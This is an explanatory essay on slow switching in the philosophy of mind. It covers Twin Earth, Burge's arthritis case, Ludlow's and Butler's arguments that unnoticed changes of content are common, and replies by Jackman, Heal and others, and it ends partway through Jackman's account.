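# How common slow switching is, for travelling humans and for continually trained models

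## What is slow switching, and why does its frequency matter?

Slow switching is an unnoticed change in what a person's words and thoughts are about, following a move to new surroundings. Someone arrives, without realising it, in a place where a familiar word applies to something different. They go on using the word as before, and after enough time the word and the thoughts it expresses come to be about the local thing instead of the old one. Nothing feels different to the person. Philosophers have discussed such cases since the late 1980s, mostly as a problem about self-knowledge, because people whose thoughts can change in this way seem unable to tell what they are thinking just by reflecting. The original stories involved trips between planets, and much of the dispute depends on whether anything similar happens to ordinary people, and how often. The same question arises for AI language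 models that developers continue to train after release, although philosophers framed it for people.

### Why thoughts might depend on surroundings

Every slow-switching story presupposes content externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's physical or social surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) associates Descartes with the rival view that a person's thoughts would have the same content whatever the outside world was like.

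The best-known argument against the Cartesian picture is a thought experiment in Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like ours and whose inhabitants even speak English. The one important difference is that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, is not H2O but a liquid with a very complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. The story is set in 1750, when chemists on neither planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, a typical English speaker on Earth, and his duplicate on Twin Earth share every belief, feeling and thought, yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his duplicate's applies to XYZ.

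Putnam argued that even in 1750 each man's word applied only to the liquid on his own planet. A person who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass and the stuff that other speakers have been calling "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on the samples themselves, and chemists may take a long time to find out. So two people can be internally identical and still talk about different things. Putnam also gave an example from Earth. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same idea of both trees, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, just as everyone else's did.

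Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the point from chemistry to social convention. He first imagines a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, the patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. (Philosophers call this readiness to let experts or the community settle what a word applies to "deference".) Burge then imagines that the patient had lived exactly the same life, with the same aches and the same words heard and spoken, but in a community where doctors, dictionary-makers and informed laypeople also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that, because nobody in this community has given the patient the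 notion of arthritis, his thoughts are about a broader category of disease instead. Later writers named this category "tharthritis".

Arthritis and tharthritis are twin concepts, meaning that they seem the same to the thinker but are about different things. Water and twin water are another pair. Burge's arthritis pair matters more for the question of frequency, because his two patients differ only in how the people around them use words. People do move between groups that use words differently, but nobody travels to a planet of XYZ.

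Some philosophers reject externalism outright, and on their view a change of surroundings cannot by itself produce a slow switch. Others accept that thoughts have contents fixed by the thinker's surroundings, but hold that they also have a "narrow" content that a change of surroundings does not affect. Most philosophers who write about switching nevertheless assume externalism and examine the problems it raises.

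### Burge's slow switch

Putnam's twins each stay on their own planet, but in 1988 Burge considered a single thinker who is moved from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the case using a character called Oscar. While Oscar sleeps, a secret government operative moves him to Twin Earth. He wakes up, notices no difference and resumes his usual activities. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O, so he is mistaken when he says there is water in his glass, which contains XYZ. But he now uses the word around XYZ and to talk with local people about XYZ, so over time it comes to refer to XYZ, and the thoughts he expresses with it change to match. He can then say truly that there is water in his glass.

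Oscar could not have noticed the change by paying closer attention to his own mind. *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004), a set of lecture notes, quotes Burge as saying that "the person would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

The delay is part of the story because few externalists think that a day trip would change what a traveller's words mean. How long it takes is much less clear. Jane Heal observed in 1998, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, that a victim asked in the first few days what he meant by "water" would point to a mixed bag of samples: what he bathed in last week, what he skated on last winter, what is in this glass now. Some of those samples are on Earth and some are not. Heal's suggestion, on Putnam's theory, is that remembered specimens serve as the standard for applying a word, and that the switch comes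 about when specimens from the new place have taken over that role. This gives a test of sorts, though no number of weeks. It also means that a count of people's moves is not yet a count of their switches. (Philosophers disagree, too, about whether the new concept replaces the old one or is added to it.)

Slow switching raises a problem for armchair self-knowledge, which is knowledge of one's own thoughts that needs no investigation of the outside world. Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, gives the example of someone who thinks that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias, and who knows at once that this was the thought. Oscar seems to lack such knowledge. To find out whether his present thought is about water or twin water, he would have to find out which liquid he has usually been using the word for, and that takes chemistry and a record of his travels. The same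 worry applies to people who have never been switched. They too cannot tell a water thought from a twin-water thought by reflection alone, and if knowing a thought requires that ability, they do not know their own water thoughts either.

### Burge's answer and the memory argument

Burge denied that the ability is required. Nobody can make the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet, because that thought is part of the judgement. Making the judgement is therefore enough to make it true, and Burge called judgements of this kind self-verifying. They remain self-verifying after a switch. Before the switch, Oscar's thought and his report of it are both about H2O, and afterwards both are about XYZ. The report takes its content from the thought it contains, so the two must match, even though Oscar doesn't know that anything has happened.

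Burge also compared self-knowledge with perception. People can know by looking that there is a cup on the table without first knowing all the conditions that make such seeing possible, and Burge saw no reason to demand more of people who know what they are thinking.

Boghossian pointed out that very few judgements about one's own mind verify themselves. A person can judge "I believe that writing requires concentration" or "I fear that writing requires concentration" without having the belief or the fear. Even "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" does not verify itself, because the judgement no longer contains the thought it reports. Yet knowing what one thought a moment ago is a central case of self-knowledge. Other critics, including Anthony Brueckner, have doubted whether a judgement counts as knowledge just because it cannot be false. For example, a lost hiker who thinks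 "I am here now" must be right, but still does not know where "here" is.

Boghossian's memory argument gives a reason to doubt that Oscar knows what his own thoughts are about. If Oscar knows something today and forgets nothing, he should still know it tomorrow. But tomorrow he will not know whether today's thought was about water or twin water unless he looks into where he has been. Since he has by stipulation forgotten nothing, Boghossian concluded that Oscar never knew which one he was thinking about.

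### Where frequency comes in

Many people's first reaction is that nobody is secretly carried to another planet while asleep, so the story has no bearing on what anyone actually knows. Epistemologists can make this objection precise with an idea that goes back to an example about barns.

*Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976) describes a man named Henry who is driving through the countryside and naming the things he sees for his son, including a barn. Henry has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and most people would agree that he knows the object is a barn. In a second version, the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and has not passed any of them, and the object in front of him is a real barn. Goldman expected readers to say that Henry does not know this in the second version, although his belief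 is still true and his evidence is the same.

Goldman argued that knowing something requires being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives, the possibilities that a person must be able to rule out. The object could always have been a façade, but the façades nearby make that possibility relevant, and from the road Henry cannot rule it out.

Goldman did not claim to know exactly what makes an alternative relevant. He asked whether it would matter if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone, and he left open whether such questions have correct answers. But he did propose some regularities in how people judge. The more likely an alternative is in the circumstances, the more readily people treat it as relevant. They are also influenced by what has been discussed, so someone who has just left a class on Descartes's evil demon may take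 seriously a possibility they would otherwise not consider.

The same reasoning applies to thoughts. Boghossian granted that a person can know there is a dime in his hand without being able to tell it from every imaginable counterfeit, and that the twin-water hypothesis is normally just as irrelevant. His argument concerned a thinker who has actually been moved back and forth between planets. For that thinker the twin concept is a relevant alternative even if he is unaware of it, just as false coins in circulation are for a shopkeeper who hasn't heard about them. Ted Warfield replied in 1992 that such a case shows only that people *could* lack armchair self-knowledge if externalism is true. People who are not in fact switched have lost none of that knowledge.

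Warfield's reply is good, but it depends on the premise that switches in the actual world are too rare to need ruling out. The thought experiments don't establish this. Burge's arthritis case gives some reason to doubt it, because it makes content depend on a community's usage, which varies over much shorter distances than chemistry does. Peter Ludlow denied the premise in 1995, arguing that switches happen to ordinary travellers and to people who move between groups that use a word differently. If Ludlow is right, many people are in Henry's position in the district of façades.

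The frequency of slow switching matters to what people in fact know about their thoughts, but not to whether externalism and armchair self-knowledge are logically compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warfield argued in 1997 that even regular switching would not make the two strictly incompatible, since both might still hold in some other possible world. Ludlow replied that losing armchair self-knowledge in the actual world would be bad enough.

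In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman considers in turn the two claims that make up the case for prevalence. The first is that slow switches happen often. The second is that twin concepts are relevant alternatives even for thinkers, or words, that have not switched. Jackman illustrates the second with money. Once counterfeits are widespread, a person may be unable to know that a coin is genuine even when no counterfeit is present. He quotes Keith Butler, who held in 1997 that common circumstances give rise to relevant alternatives "simply because their general prevalence indicates that they might easily have occurred". If that holds for concepts, widespread slow switching threatens the self-knowledge even of people who have not switched.

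Each claim has to be tested separately, because either could be true without the other. If switches happened every day, but only to emigrants and only with the names of a few vegetables, the occurrence claim would be true. But someone who has never left home and is thinking about water might be no worse off than Henry would be if the façades were in Sweden. The relevance claim might hold in some conversations even if switches were very rare. Epistemic contextualists think the standards for knowing shift with the context, so that seriously raising a strange possibility can be enough to make it relevant, however rarely it comes true.

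The tests also require different evidence. Testing the occurrence claim requires facts about how groups differ in their use of words and how people move between groups, together with a theory of when such a move changes content. Testing the relevance claim also requires a theory of knowledge, which must specify whether the rate of switching is measured per person, per word, or per move to a new community. This raises another form of Goldman's question about Sweden, which is whether a switch in the content of one traveller's word for a disease has any bearing on a neighbour's word for water.

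## Why did Ludlow think that slow switching is common?

Ludlow was answering a short paper by Ted Warfield, *Privileged self-knowledge and externalism are compatible* (1992). Warfield had set out the slow-switching argument as three premises, to show how little follows from them. The first is that to know a thought by introspection, a person must be able to tell it apart, by introspection, from every relevant alternative. The second is that nobody can tell a water thought from a twin-water thought by introspection. The third is that if someone is actually being switched between planets, twin-water thoughts are relevant alternatives for that person. Critics of armchair self-knowledge wanted to conclude that someone thinking about water does not know by introspection that they are thinking about water. But the third premise applies only to people who are actually being switched, and nothing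 else in the argument shows that anybody is.

Warfield was willing to grant all three premises. He thought they show only that externalism does not guarantee introspective self-knowledge, and he saw no reason why self-knowledge must be guaranteed.

A critic could either insist on the guarantee or try to show that switching really happens. Ludlow took the second approach in his 1995 paper *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and the Prevalence of Slow Switching*, which appeared in *Analysis*, the journal that had also published Warfield's paper.

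### The argument in steps

Ludlow argues that if externalism is true, and especially if Burge is right that a community's usage helps to fix what its members think, then the contents of people's thoughts change unnoticed in ordinary life. The reconstruction below follows later accounts of the argument in Jackman's *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Bartholain's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Externalist Internalism* (2023). The wording and numbering are not Ludlow's own.

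1. What a person's word applies to, and what the thoughts expressed with it are about, depends on the usage of the community to which the person defers.
2. Different communities, and different groups within a community, use the same word for different things.
3. People move between these groups without noticing the difference in usage.
4. So the contents of people's thoughts change without their noticing, and this is common.
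5. A possibility that is generally prevalent is a relevant alternative even on occasions when it does not come about.
6. So twin concepts are relevant alternatives even for thoughts that have not switched.

Step 6 and Warfield's first two premises together imply that people in the actual world do not know by introspection what they are thinking. Steps 1 to 4 support the occurrence claim, and steps 5 and 6 extend the argument to the relevance claim.

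The first three premises show that unnoticed changes of content happen, but not that they are common, as step 4 claims. How common they are depends on how many words differ in meaning between groups, how many people move from one group to another, and how often they stay long enough for the content to change. Ludlow's examples need to suggest that these numbers are large.

### Biff and the salad greens

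Ludlow's main character is Biff, who travels between the United States and the United Kingdom. American and British English swap the words "chicory" and "endive". According to Bartholain, Americans use "chicory" for the plant *Cichorium endivia* and the British use it for *Cichorium intybus*. Both are salad greens, and most people cannot tell them apart by sight or taste.

Suppose that Biff grew up in America and knows only that chicory is a leafy thing people put in salads. His word "chicory" still applies to *Cichorium endivia* because he leaves it to other Americans to settle what chicory is, much as Putnam's word "elm" applied to elms although he could not recognise one. Biff then spends a long time in Britain, where he buys chicory, talks about it with British friends and would accept correction from a British greengrocer. If Burge is right about deference, Biff's word eventually applies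 to *Cichorium intybus*. Bartholain gives the example of the sentence "chicory is rich in vitamin A". It expresses a belief about one plant when the traveller lands and about another some years later, although to the traveller it seems the same belief throughout.

This is a version of Burge's arthritis case in which the speaker moves between language communities. Burge had to imagine a community in which doctors use "arthritis" more broadly, whereas British English exists and people can move to Britain. Biff doesn't have to be moved secretly either. He knows that he has changed countries, but doesn't know that the change affects this word.

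For a case like Biff's to count as slow switching, the philosopher Jessica Brown, whose 2004 discussion Bartholain summarises, requires that the two communities define a shared word slightly differently, that the speaker doesn't know this, and that the speaker still uses the word competently in both places. A tourist who orders chicory once in a London restaurant fails the last requirement, because he is just misapplying an American word.

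Brown's requirements also exclude many of the words that first come to mind. Bartholain lists "jelly", "pants" and "wasp" as further words that differ between American and British English, but an American in London who calls trousers "pants" will probably soon learn the difference. The best candidates are words whose two uses are so close that someone could speak fluently for years without being corrected. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010), which describes an unwitting move between linguistic communities as "not so far-fetched", gives the example of "billion", which traditionally meant a million million in British usage and means a thousand million in American usage. Most people have no feel for either number, so someone could go a long time without noticing that the people around them meant the other one.

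In 1997, Keith Butler retold the chicory story with a native speaker of American English who stays in Britain "for an extended period of time" and only partly knows what the word means. Butler concluded that she is a victim of slow switching. Jackman describes Ludlow's treatment of such cases as more guarded than Butler's, and objects that living in Britain and being ready to defer to speakers there would not be enough to change what the traveller's word is about.

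Even if every such traveller switches, a few words for vegetables and one for a number are too few to show that switching is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the chicory case looks atypical. Most people never settle in another English-speaking country, and those who do still mean the same things by nearly all their words.

### Philosophers and "pragmatism"

Ludlow therefore moved from nations to smaller groups. He pointed out that different philosophical circles use "pragmatism" for different but superficially similar theses. Someone who moves between circles may begin to talk about, and have beliefs about, a different doctrine under the same name. Groups of every kind use ordinary words in special ways, so the potential for an undetected switch might be as widespread as polysemy, in which one word has several related meanings.

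Bartholain gives a version in which the newcomer comes from outside philosophy. In everyday English a pragmatist is a practical person who does not stand on principle, while in philosophy a pragmatist belongs to a particular school of thought. A person who begins to spend time with philosophers, and defers to them on terminology, may acquire the philosophical concept. Pragmatists in either sense are supposed not to believe in principles, and this overlap can keep the newcomer from noticing that there are two concepts.

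If this case works, it supports the claim that slow switching is common far more strongly than Biff's case does. Nearly everyone changes jobs, takes up a hobby or starts reading about an unfamiliar subject, and each brings contact with people who use some familiar words in their own way.

Premise 1 is much less secure, however. Burge's patient belonged to one community, where doctors settled what "arthritis" meant. Bartholain's newcomer still talks to family and old friends who use "pragmatist" in the everyday sense, so it isn't obvious that the philosophers' usage should now determine what the newcomer means by the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of armchair self-knowledge can also point out that moves of this kind are not slow. A person who spends Tuesday evenings with philosophers and the rest of the week elsewhere moves between groups often but never stays long.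 Ludlow needs people to move often and also to stay long enough for the contents of their thoughts to change, and moves between subgroups meet the first condition much more readily than the second.

Bartholain has a related doubt about small groups, because the less separate a group is from the wider community, the more likely it is that a newcomer has learned a new application of an old concept rather than a second concept. Her clearest case of a social switch is therefore a bilingual speaker, Olivia, who grows up spending summers in England and winters in France. In English a prune is a dried plum, but in French a *prune* is a fresh plum and the dried fruit is a *pruneau*. Olivia thinks that "prune" means the same in both languages and differs only in pronunciation, so she takes "I love prune tarts" to express the same belief as "J'adore les tartes aux prunes", although the first is about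 dried plums and the second about fresh ones. The speakers of each language determine what its word means, and Olivia is competent enough in both languages to count as having both concepts.

Olivia's case is more convincing than the "pragmatism" case, but there are far fewer people like her. Ludlow faces this difficulty in general. It is plausible that a newcomer's concept has changed when the two communities are sharply separated, but relatively few people move between such communities. Everyone moves between overlapping circles, but it is much easier to deny that their concepts change when they do.

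Brown draws a stronger conclusion from a similar tension. If people moved constantly between two communities, their usage would tend to merge, because speakers would begin to defer to the same experts. Any remaining differences would become well known, and speakers tend to mark such differences with different words, so frequent movement would undermine premises 2 and 3. Brown infers that switching could never become the norm, and that it is not normally relevant to people's knowledge of their thoughts. Bartholain accepts the first inference but rejects the second, because things can happen regularly without happening most of the time. The British government changes fairly often, for example, but not on most days. She guesses that socially produced switches happen to a person a handful of times in a lifetime.

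Ludlow can accept Brown's point about the norm, since his argument does not need most thoughts to have switched. But a handful of switches per lifetime is far fewer than the comparison with polysemy suggests. We can use a dictionary to see how many words have several meanings, and so how many switches could happen, but not how many speakers have undergone one.

### Counterfeit coins

Even if steps 1 to 4 succeed, Warfield could concede that Biff may lack introspective knowledge of the thoughts in question and still hold that everyone else has such knowledge of their own thoughts. He had already made this concession about people who are switched, and adding that some of them live in London would barely change his position. Ludlow needs premise 5 to extend the argument to thoughts that have not switched, and he supports it with the analogy to counterfeit money that Jackman later took up.

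A shopkeeper in a country full of convincing counterfeit coins might happen to have only genuine ones in her till. When she picks one up, she correctly believes that it is genuine. But she would have believed the same about a fake, and she could easily have been holding one. So it seems wrong to say that she knows it is genuine, even though there are no fakes in the shop.

In the analogy, the genuine coin stands for a thought that has not switched, and the fake stands for a twin concept. The shopkeeper cannot spot a fake, just as the thinker cannot tell twin concepts apart by reflection. Boghossian had used false coins only for a thinker who really was being moved between planets. Ludlow extended the comparison to people and words that have never switched.

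Butler accepts premise 5 on the grounds that whatever is prevalent might easily have happened here too. This is plausible for coins because they circulate. The coins in the shopkeeper's till came from the same supply as the fakes, and the next customer may hand her one. Words are like coins only when the speaker could easily come across the rival use. A philosophy student who moves among seminars might easily have picked up a different concept of pragmatism. It is harder to see how a man who has never left Ohio and knows nobody British could easily have come to use "chicory" in the British way. Premise 5 is therefore most convincing for the subgroup cases, where step 4 is weakest.

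### Butler's cola drinker

Butler also argued that slow switching is common in a way that doesn't depend on differences in language. He assumed, and said he believed, that colas sold under the same brand name in Europe and the United States differ slightly in make-up, but too slightly for ordinary drinkers to notice. He called them E-colas and U-colas. He then imagined a woman who has spent a fair amount of time in both places and drunk both colas without knowing that they differ.

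Butler argued that externalism seems to entail that the woman has "unwittingly" developed two concepts, one for each product. When she has a thought that she would express as "colas taste good", she is using one of these concepts, and the other is a relevant alternative. She cannot tell an E-cola thought from a U-cola thought, so on Butler's reasoning she does not know what she is thinking.

This argument replaces Ludlow's first two premises. It relies on Putnam's idea that what a word applies to depends on the hidden make-up of the stuff the speaker has dealt with, rather than on deference to a community. It also replaces groups that use a word differently with products that differ from place to place but share a name. Butler still needs premise 3, that people move between the places without noticing the difference. He needs premise 5 only to extend the result to people who have never crossed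 the Atlantic, since the cola drinker has encountered both products.

Butler and Ludlow also seem to differ about what happens to the traveller's old concept. Butler's cola drinker ends up with two concepts for one word, which is conceptual addition. Bartholain counts Ludlow among those who think that a traveller loses the old concept after enough time, which is conceptual replacement. Butler's reading makes it easier to see why the twin concept is a relevant alternative for the cola drinker, because she still has it and might have used it in this thought.

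Butler extended the argument to beers, pizzas, flowers and any other kind whose sub-varieties look alike but differ underneath, so there could be an enormous number of examples. The argument might even apply to people who stay at home, if a manufacturer quietly changes a drink's recipe and they go on drinking the new version for years.

A difference in the local stuff does not always change what a word is about, though. Bartholain describes someone who moves from a region of elms to a region of beeches and calls the beeches "elms" for years. If the newcomer keeps in touch with people who use "elm" for elms, the word still applies to elms, and the newcomer has said many false things about elms. Butler's traveller is more likely to switch, because European drinkers already use the brand name for the European product. Butler's argument may therefore still depend on what the people around her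 call things, even though it does not require a difference in language.

Butler also needs a way to decide which differences in make-up matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the admixtures in tap water vary between municipalities. If every such difference produced a new concept, anyone who moved to the next town could in time come to mean something different by "water". Few externalists would want that result, since hard water is still water, whereas Putnam's XYZ was supposed to be a different liquid. Butler complained that externalists rarely explain how to pick out the relevant kinds. Jackman replies that a brand name more plausibly names whatever the company makes, in which case E-colas and U-colas are the same kind of thing and the traveller has only one concept.

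## Does joining a new community change what a traveller's words mean?

Biff's word "chicory" changes meaning in Britain only if people's words follow the usage of whichever community they defer to. Henry Jackman accepts content externalism but thinks that applying it this way makes switching far too easy. This way of applying it is clearest in Butler's version of the chicory story.

### Why the traveller defers

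Jackman objects in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that a traveller's readiness to defer does not by itself change what his word is about, if it depends on his not knowing that the two usages differ. Suppose Biff picks up a head of *Cichorium endivia* in a London market and calls it chicory, and the greengrocer tells him it is endive. He may well accept the correction, because he assumes that they use the word in the same way and that she knows more about salad. If she then explained that Americans and the British swap the two names, he would probably say that he had been right about the plant and had used the American name for it.

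Jackman (2005), in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, asks whether later usage can help to settle what earlier speakers meant, and draws a distinction that is useful here. Deference is epistemic when speakers adopt others' usage because those others have learned something about the world. People stopped calling whales fish when they discovered how much whales have in common with mammals, and they concluded that the old belief was false. Deference is pragmatic when speakers adopt others' usage only to talk as they do. Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, gives the example of a British immigrant to the United States who may stop calling American cookies "biscuits" so that people understand her, without deciding that any of her earlier remarks about biscuits were mistaken.

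Burge's arthritis patient defers epistemically. His doctor knows more about the disease, and he goes home thinking he was wrong about his thigh. Biff, once he knows the facts, would defer pragmatically, if at all. So the chicory case lacks a speaker who would count his own earlier belief as an error, and having such a speaker helped make Burge's case persuasive.

Ludlow could answer that this test also rules out switches that most externalists accept. If Oscar learned of his night-time journey to Twin Earth, he too might say that he had been calling the wrong liquid "water" ever since. Yet most externalists hold that after enough years there, his word applies to XYZ. So what a word means can't depend only on what its speaker would say on learning the facts.

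Jackman can agree, because he thinks use matters as well. He allows that things may be different for a traveller who discusses "chicory" a significant amount in England and no longer does in North America. Butler's traveller stays for a long time, and Ludlow could add that she buys the local plant and talks about it, so the two sides may be closer than they look. But a person can live in Britain for ten years and hardly mention chicory. If use is what changes a word's meaning, each word has to switch separately, and someone who emigrates may switch only the few words that come up every week.

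Michael Tye's work suggests an answer that gives deference a larger role, and de Sá Pereira (2016) takes up his argument in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism*. A switched speaker who is asked what she means by "water" will point to samples of XYZ, since there is no H2O around, and the local experts will agree that the word applies to XYZ alone. De Sá Pereira doubts that someone who defers to those experts can also keep a link through memory to the liquid she used to drink. British botanists would be just as unanimous about what "chicory" applies to. But the argument depends on the speaker now deferring to the local experts, which Jackman questions. Biff is also less cut off than Oscar, since he can telephone his mother in Ohio, and the plant that Americans call chicory is on sale in the same London market under another name.

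Koch and Wiegmann (2021), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, tested whether ordinary speakers' judgements fit Saul Kripke's or Gareth Evans's view of reference. On Kripke's view, a word goes on referring to whatever its introducers applied it to, provided that later speakers don't intend to use it differently. On Evans's view, a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it, so its reference can change without anyone intending it to. In two online experiments, lay people read variants of the Twin Earth story and judged that "water" and "salt" switch reference after speakers have constantly applied them to a different kind of stuff, which favours Evans.

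This supports slow switching in general, but it gives less support to Ludlow's premise. Koch and Wiegmann explain the idea with a case in which a group of people from Earth settles on an uninhabited Twin Earth. The settlers have nobody new to defer to, so long use of the word for the new stuff is enough for the switch. Jackman also requires use in the chicory case, and he relies on Evans's framework to explain why merely being in England would not be enough.

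### Colas, pizzas and robins

Butler's cola argument does not depend on deference. Jackman replies that a brand name applies to whatever the company makes. He treats a cola brand as a "corporate kind" rather than a natural kind like water, so a rival company's drink wouldn't be that brand of cola even if the rival copied the formula exactly. The traveller's word would switch only if an unrelated European company happened to use the same name, which is far rarer than a change of recipe.

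Jackman says that a similar reply works for all of Butler's cases. It plainly works for branded beers, but pizza is not a brand and flowers are not manufactured. Butler could insist that these words apply to things with a particular hidden make-up, which varies from place to place. Jackman's 2015 paper provides material for an answer. Putnam held that "water" applies to whatever shares the important properties of the local samples, and that importance depends on people's interests. Where people care mainly about how something looks, tastes and serves their purposes, the word may pick out a functional kind, which covers anything that does the job. "Pizza" surely works like this for nearly everyone, so a traveller who eats pizza made with a different flour in Naples does not acquire a second concept.

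Butler's argument is strongest for words that speakers do use for a natural kind, in places where the local kind differs. Jackman gives a better example than Butler's own. Someone moves permanently from Great Britain to the United States without realising that "robin" refers to a different bird there, and cannot tell the two birds apart. The emigrant must pay little attention to birds, since the American robin is a good deal larger. But robins turn up in gardens and in conversation much more often than chicory does, and the neighbours already use the word for the local species, so if any ordinary traveller's word switches, "robin" probably does.

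### Slow moves and quick ones

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists usually hold that a quick switch does not change contents. This makes sense if content depends on accumulated use, because an evening in new company adds only a few uses to thousands of old ones.

Nobody has said convincingly how long a slow switch must take. In *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, Mandik (2010) imagines Slow Earth, a version of Twin Earth where almost everything takes a hundred times longer. If Oscar's word for water would switch after a year on Twin Earth, would it take a hundred years on Slow Earth, where that is only one local year? Mandik argues that externalists who say yes end up contradicting themselves about what determines the content of thoughts about time, such as thoughts about hours. He is arguing against externalism itself, but the puzzle also suggests that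 calendar time is the wrong measure. The "few years" in these stories is a stipulation, and the number and importance of a speaker's dealings with the new thing seem more likely to matter.

Ludlow also can't easily claim that moves between social groups take effect faster than moves between planets. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, considers a referee's suggestion that earthbound switches might destroy old concepts even if Twin Earth switches do not. He sees no relevant difference, because in both cases any effect comes only after a significant period of interaction.

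The most common of Ludlow's subgroup cases, such as the person who spends only Tuesday evenings with philosophers, do not meet this standard. Repeated movement between communities does not necessarily produce a switch either. Jackman thinks that if a speaker continually goes back and forth, the word's meaning is likely to become indeterminate, so that there is no fact about which of the two things it applies to. Evans similarly held that once a community has unknowingly confused two bearers of a name for some time, the name no longer refers to either.

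Some subgroup cases still qualify as slow switching. Someone who leaves one circle for another and stays there for years, using the word mainly with the new people, is much like the emigrant with the robins. But the person must also fail to notice the difference, which is less likely for "pragmatism" than for most words because philosophers often ask each other what they mean by it. A better candidate is a social worker who moves to an agency whose staff count slightly different cases as neglect. The word comes up daily, and she may never compare the two agencies' definitions. Even then, one could say that the agencies share a concept but disagree about what neglect is, in which case the move has changed only her beliefs.

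### Does the old concept survive?

Externalists disagree about what happens to a traveller's old concept if the word that expressed it comes to apply to the local thing. De Sá Pereira lists Ludlow, William Lycan and Tye as proponents of conceptual replacement, on which the traveller loses the old concept, and Kraay discusses Anthony Brueckner and Sven Bernecker as philosophers whose arguments assume it. Defenders of conceptual addition, on which the traveller keeps the old concept alongside the new one, include Burge, John Gibbons, Kevin Falvey and Kraay. Boghossian assumed replacement in his memory argument but thought addition perfectly coherent and more interesting.

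Burge wrote in 1998 that "cohabitation was always the assumed case", rather than replacement. He thinks of concepts as abilities, and thinks that moving around and acquiring new abilities does not generally destroy old ones, especially when the person still has a good memory and a use for them. Gibbons similarly said that it is easy to see how contact with a new substance could give someone a concept, but much harder to see how it could take one away.

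Ludlow replied that the old contents must fade, because the traveller now lives in a new network of causal and social relations. He applied this to memory too, and held that a person's surroundings at the time of remembering determine what the memory is about. Awkwardly, this means that if Biff remembers that his grandmother put chicory in her salads, then after enough years in Britain his memory is about a plant she never served. Ludlow came to accept that such memories are literally false, but thought them useful. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will believe on Twin Earth that people can drown in twin water, which is just as useful to know there.

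Kraay objects to this because it makes all memories of that kind false after a switch. But he admits that Burge's claim about what memory preserves and Ludlow's claim about what fades are both empirical, and that neither offers scientific evidence. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, likewise complains that the debate has overlooked what scientists know about memory.

How often switches happen depends partly on this dispute. If a switch requires losing the old concept, a traveller who often thinks about home, or visits each summer, may never complete one. Many more travellers switch if gaining a second concept is enough. Some versions of addition have a less tidy result than two separate concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that the new concept might cover both liquids, or that it might be indeterminate which concept the traveller's word expresses.

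### When is a switch complete?

Heal (1998), replying to Tye, doubted that the process ever finishes. She imagined Oscar saying on Twin Earth that water is the only thing he drinks now, but that many years ago he drank water fortified with gin. The first "water" seems to be about the XYZ in front of him, so if he uses the word in one sense throughout, his memory is about XYZ too. But the second "water" seems to be about the H2O he drank on Earth, and by the same reasoning his remark about the present is about H2O. Heal saw no general reason to start from one use rather than the other.

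Heal asked, "Under what conditions, then, is a switch complete?" Her answer depends on the remembered specimens that serve as the standard for applying a word. As long as Oscar remembers the pond he skated on as a boy, and would still offer it as an example of water, specimens from the new place have not completely replaced the old ones as that standard. She concluded that they probably never will, and that Oscar has simply confused two natural kinds.

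If Heal is right, the cases Ludlow describes are real but are not cases of slow switching. The emigrant who has watched robins in both countries is confused about robins, and there may be many people like her, but her word has not switched from one bird to the other. A complete switch would be most likely in people who retain almost nothing from their old surroundings, such as someone who emigrated as a small child.

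Goldberg (2005), in *(Nonstandard) lessons of world-switching cases*, was more willing to say what a switched speaker means on a given occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his default is to interpret the speaker's words by the current surroundings. This default does not apply if the speaker has only just arrived. It also may not apply if the speaker's reasons for a belief make sense only with the word's old meaning, or if the speaker intends to report a particular remembered event that took place in the old surroundings. Goldberg suggested that either of these last two conditions is enough if the speaker, on learning of the switch, would also reject the interpretation based on the new surroundings. So Oscar's order in a restaurant is about XYZ, but his story about the gin can still be about H2O.

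### Reference that depends on what matters

Jackman expects his own 2015 account to reach much the same conclusions as Goldberg's, but says that Goldberg describes where each meaning occurs without explaining why. Jackman's explanation belongs to metasemantics, the theory of what gives words and thoughts their content. He argues that when a speaker's beliefs conflict, we should interpret the speaker's words so that the true beliefs are the ones the speaker would keep after noticing the conflict. Which beliefs the speaker would keep can depend on the speaker's purposes, so what a word refers to can depend on them too.

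His first example, which doesn't involve travel, is about Frank, a freckled seven-year-old who has covered his school with graffiti and who is, perhaps unknown to the speaker, adopted. In "The principal should call Frank's mother", "mother" applies to the woman bringing him up. In "Frank probably gets those freckles from his mother", it applies to the woman whose genes he has. The speaker's beliefs about mothers don't change between the two sentences, but different beliefs matter to each.

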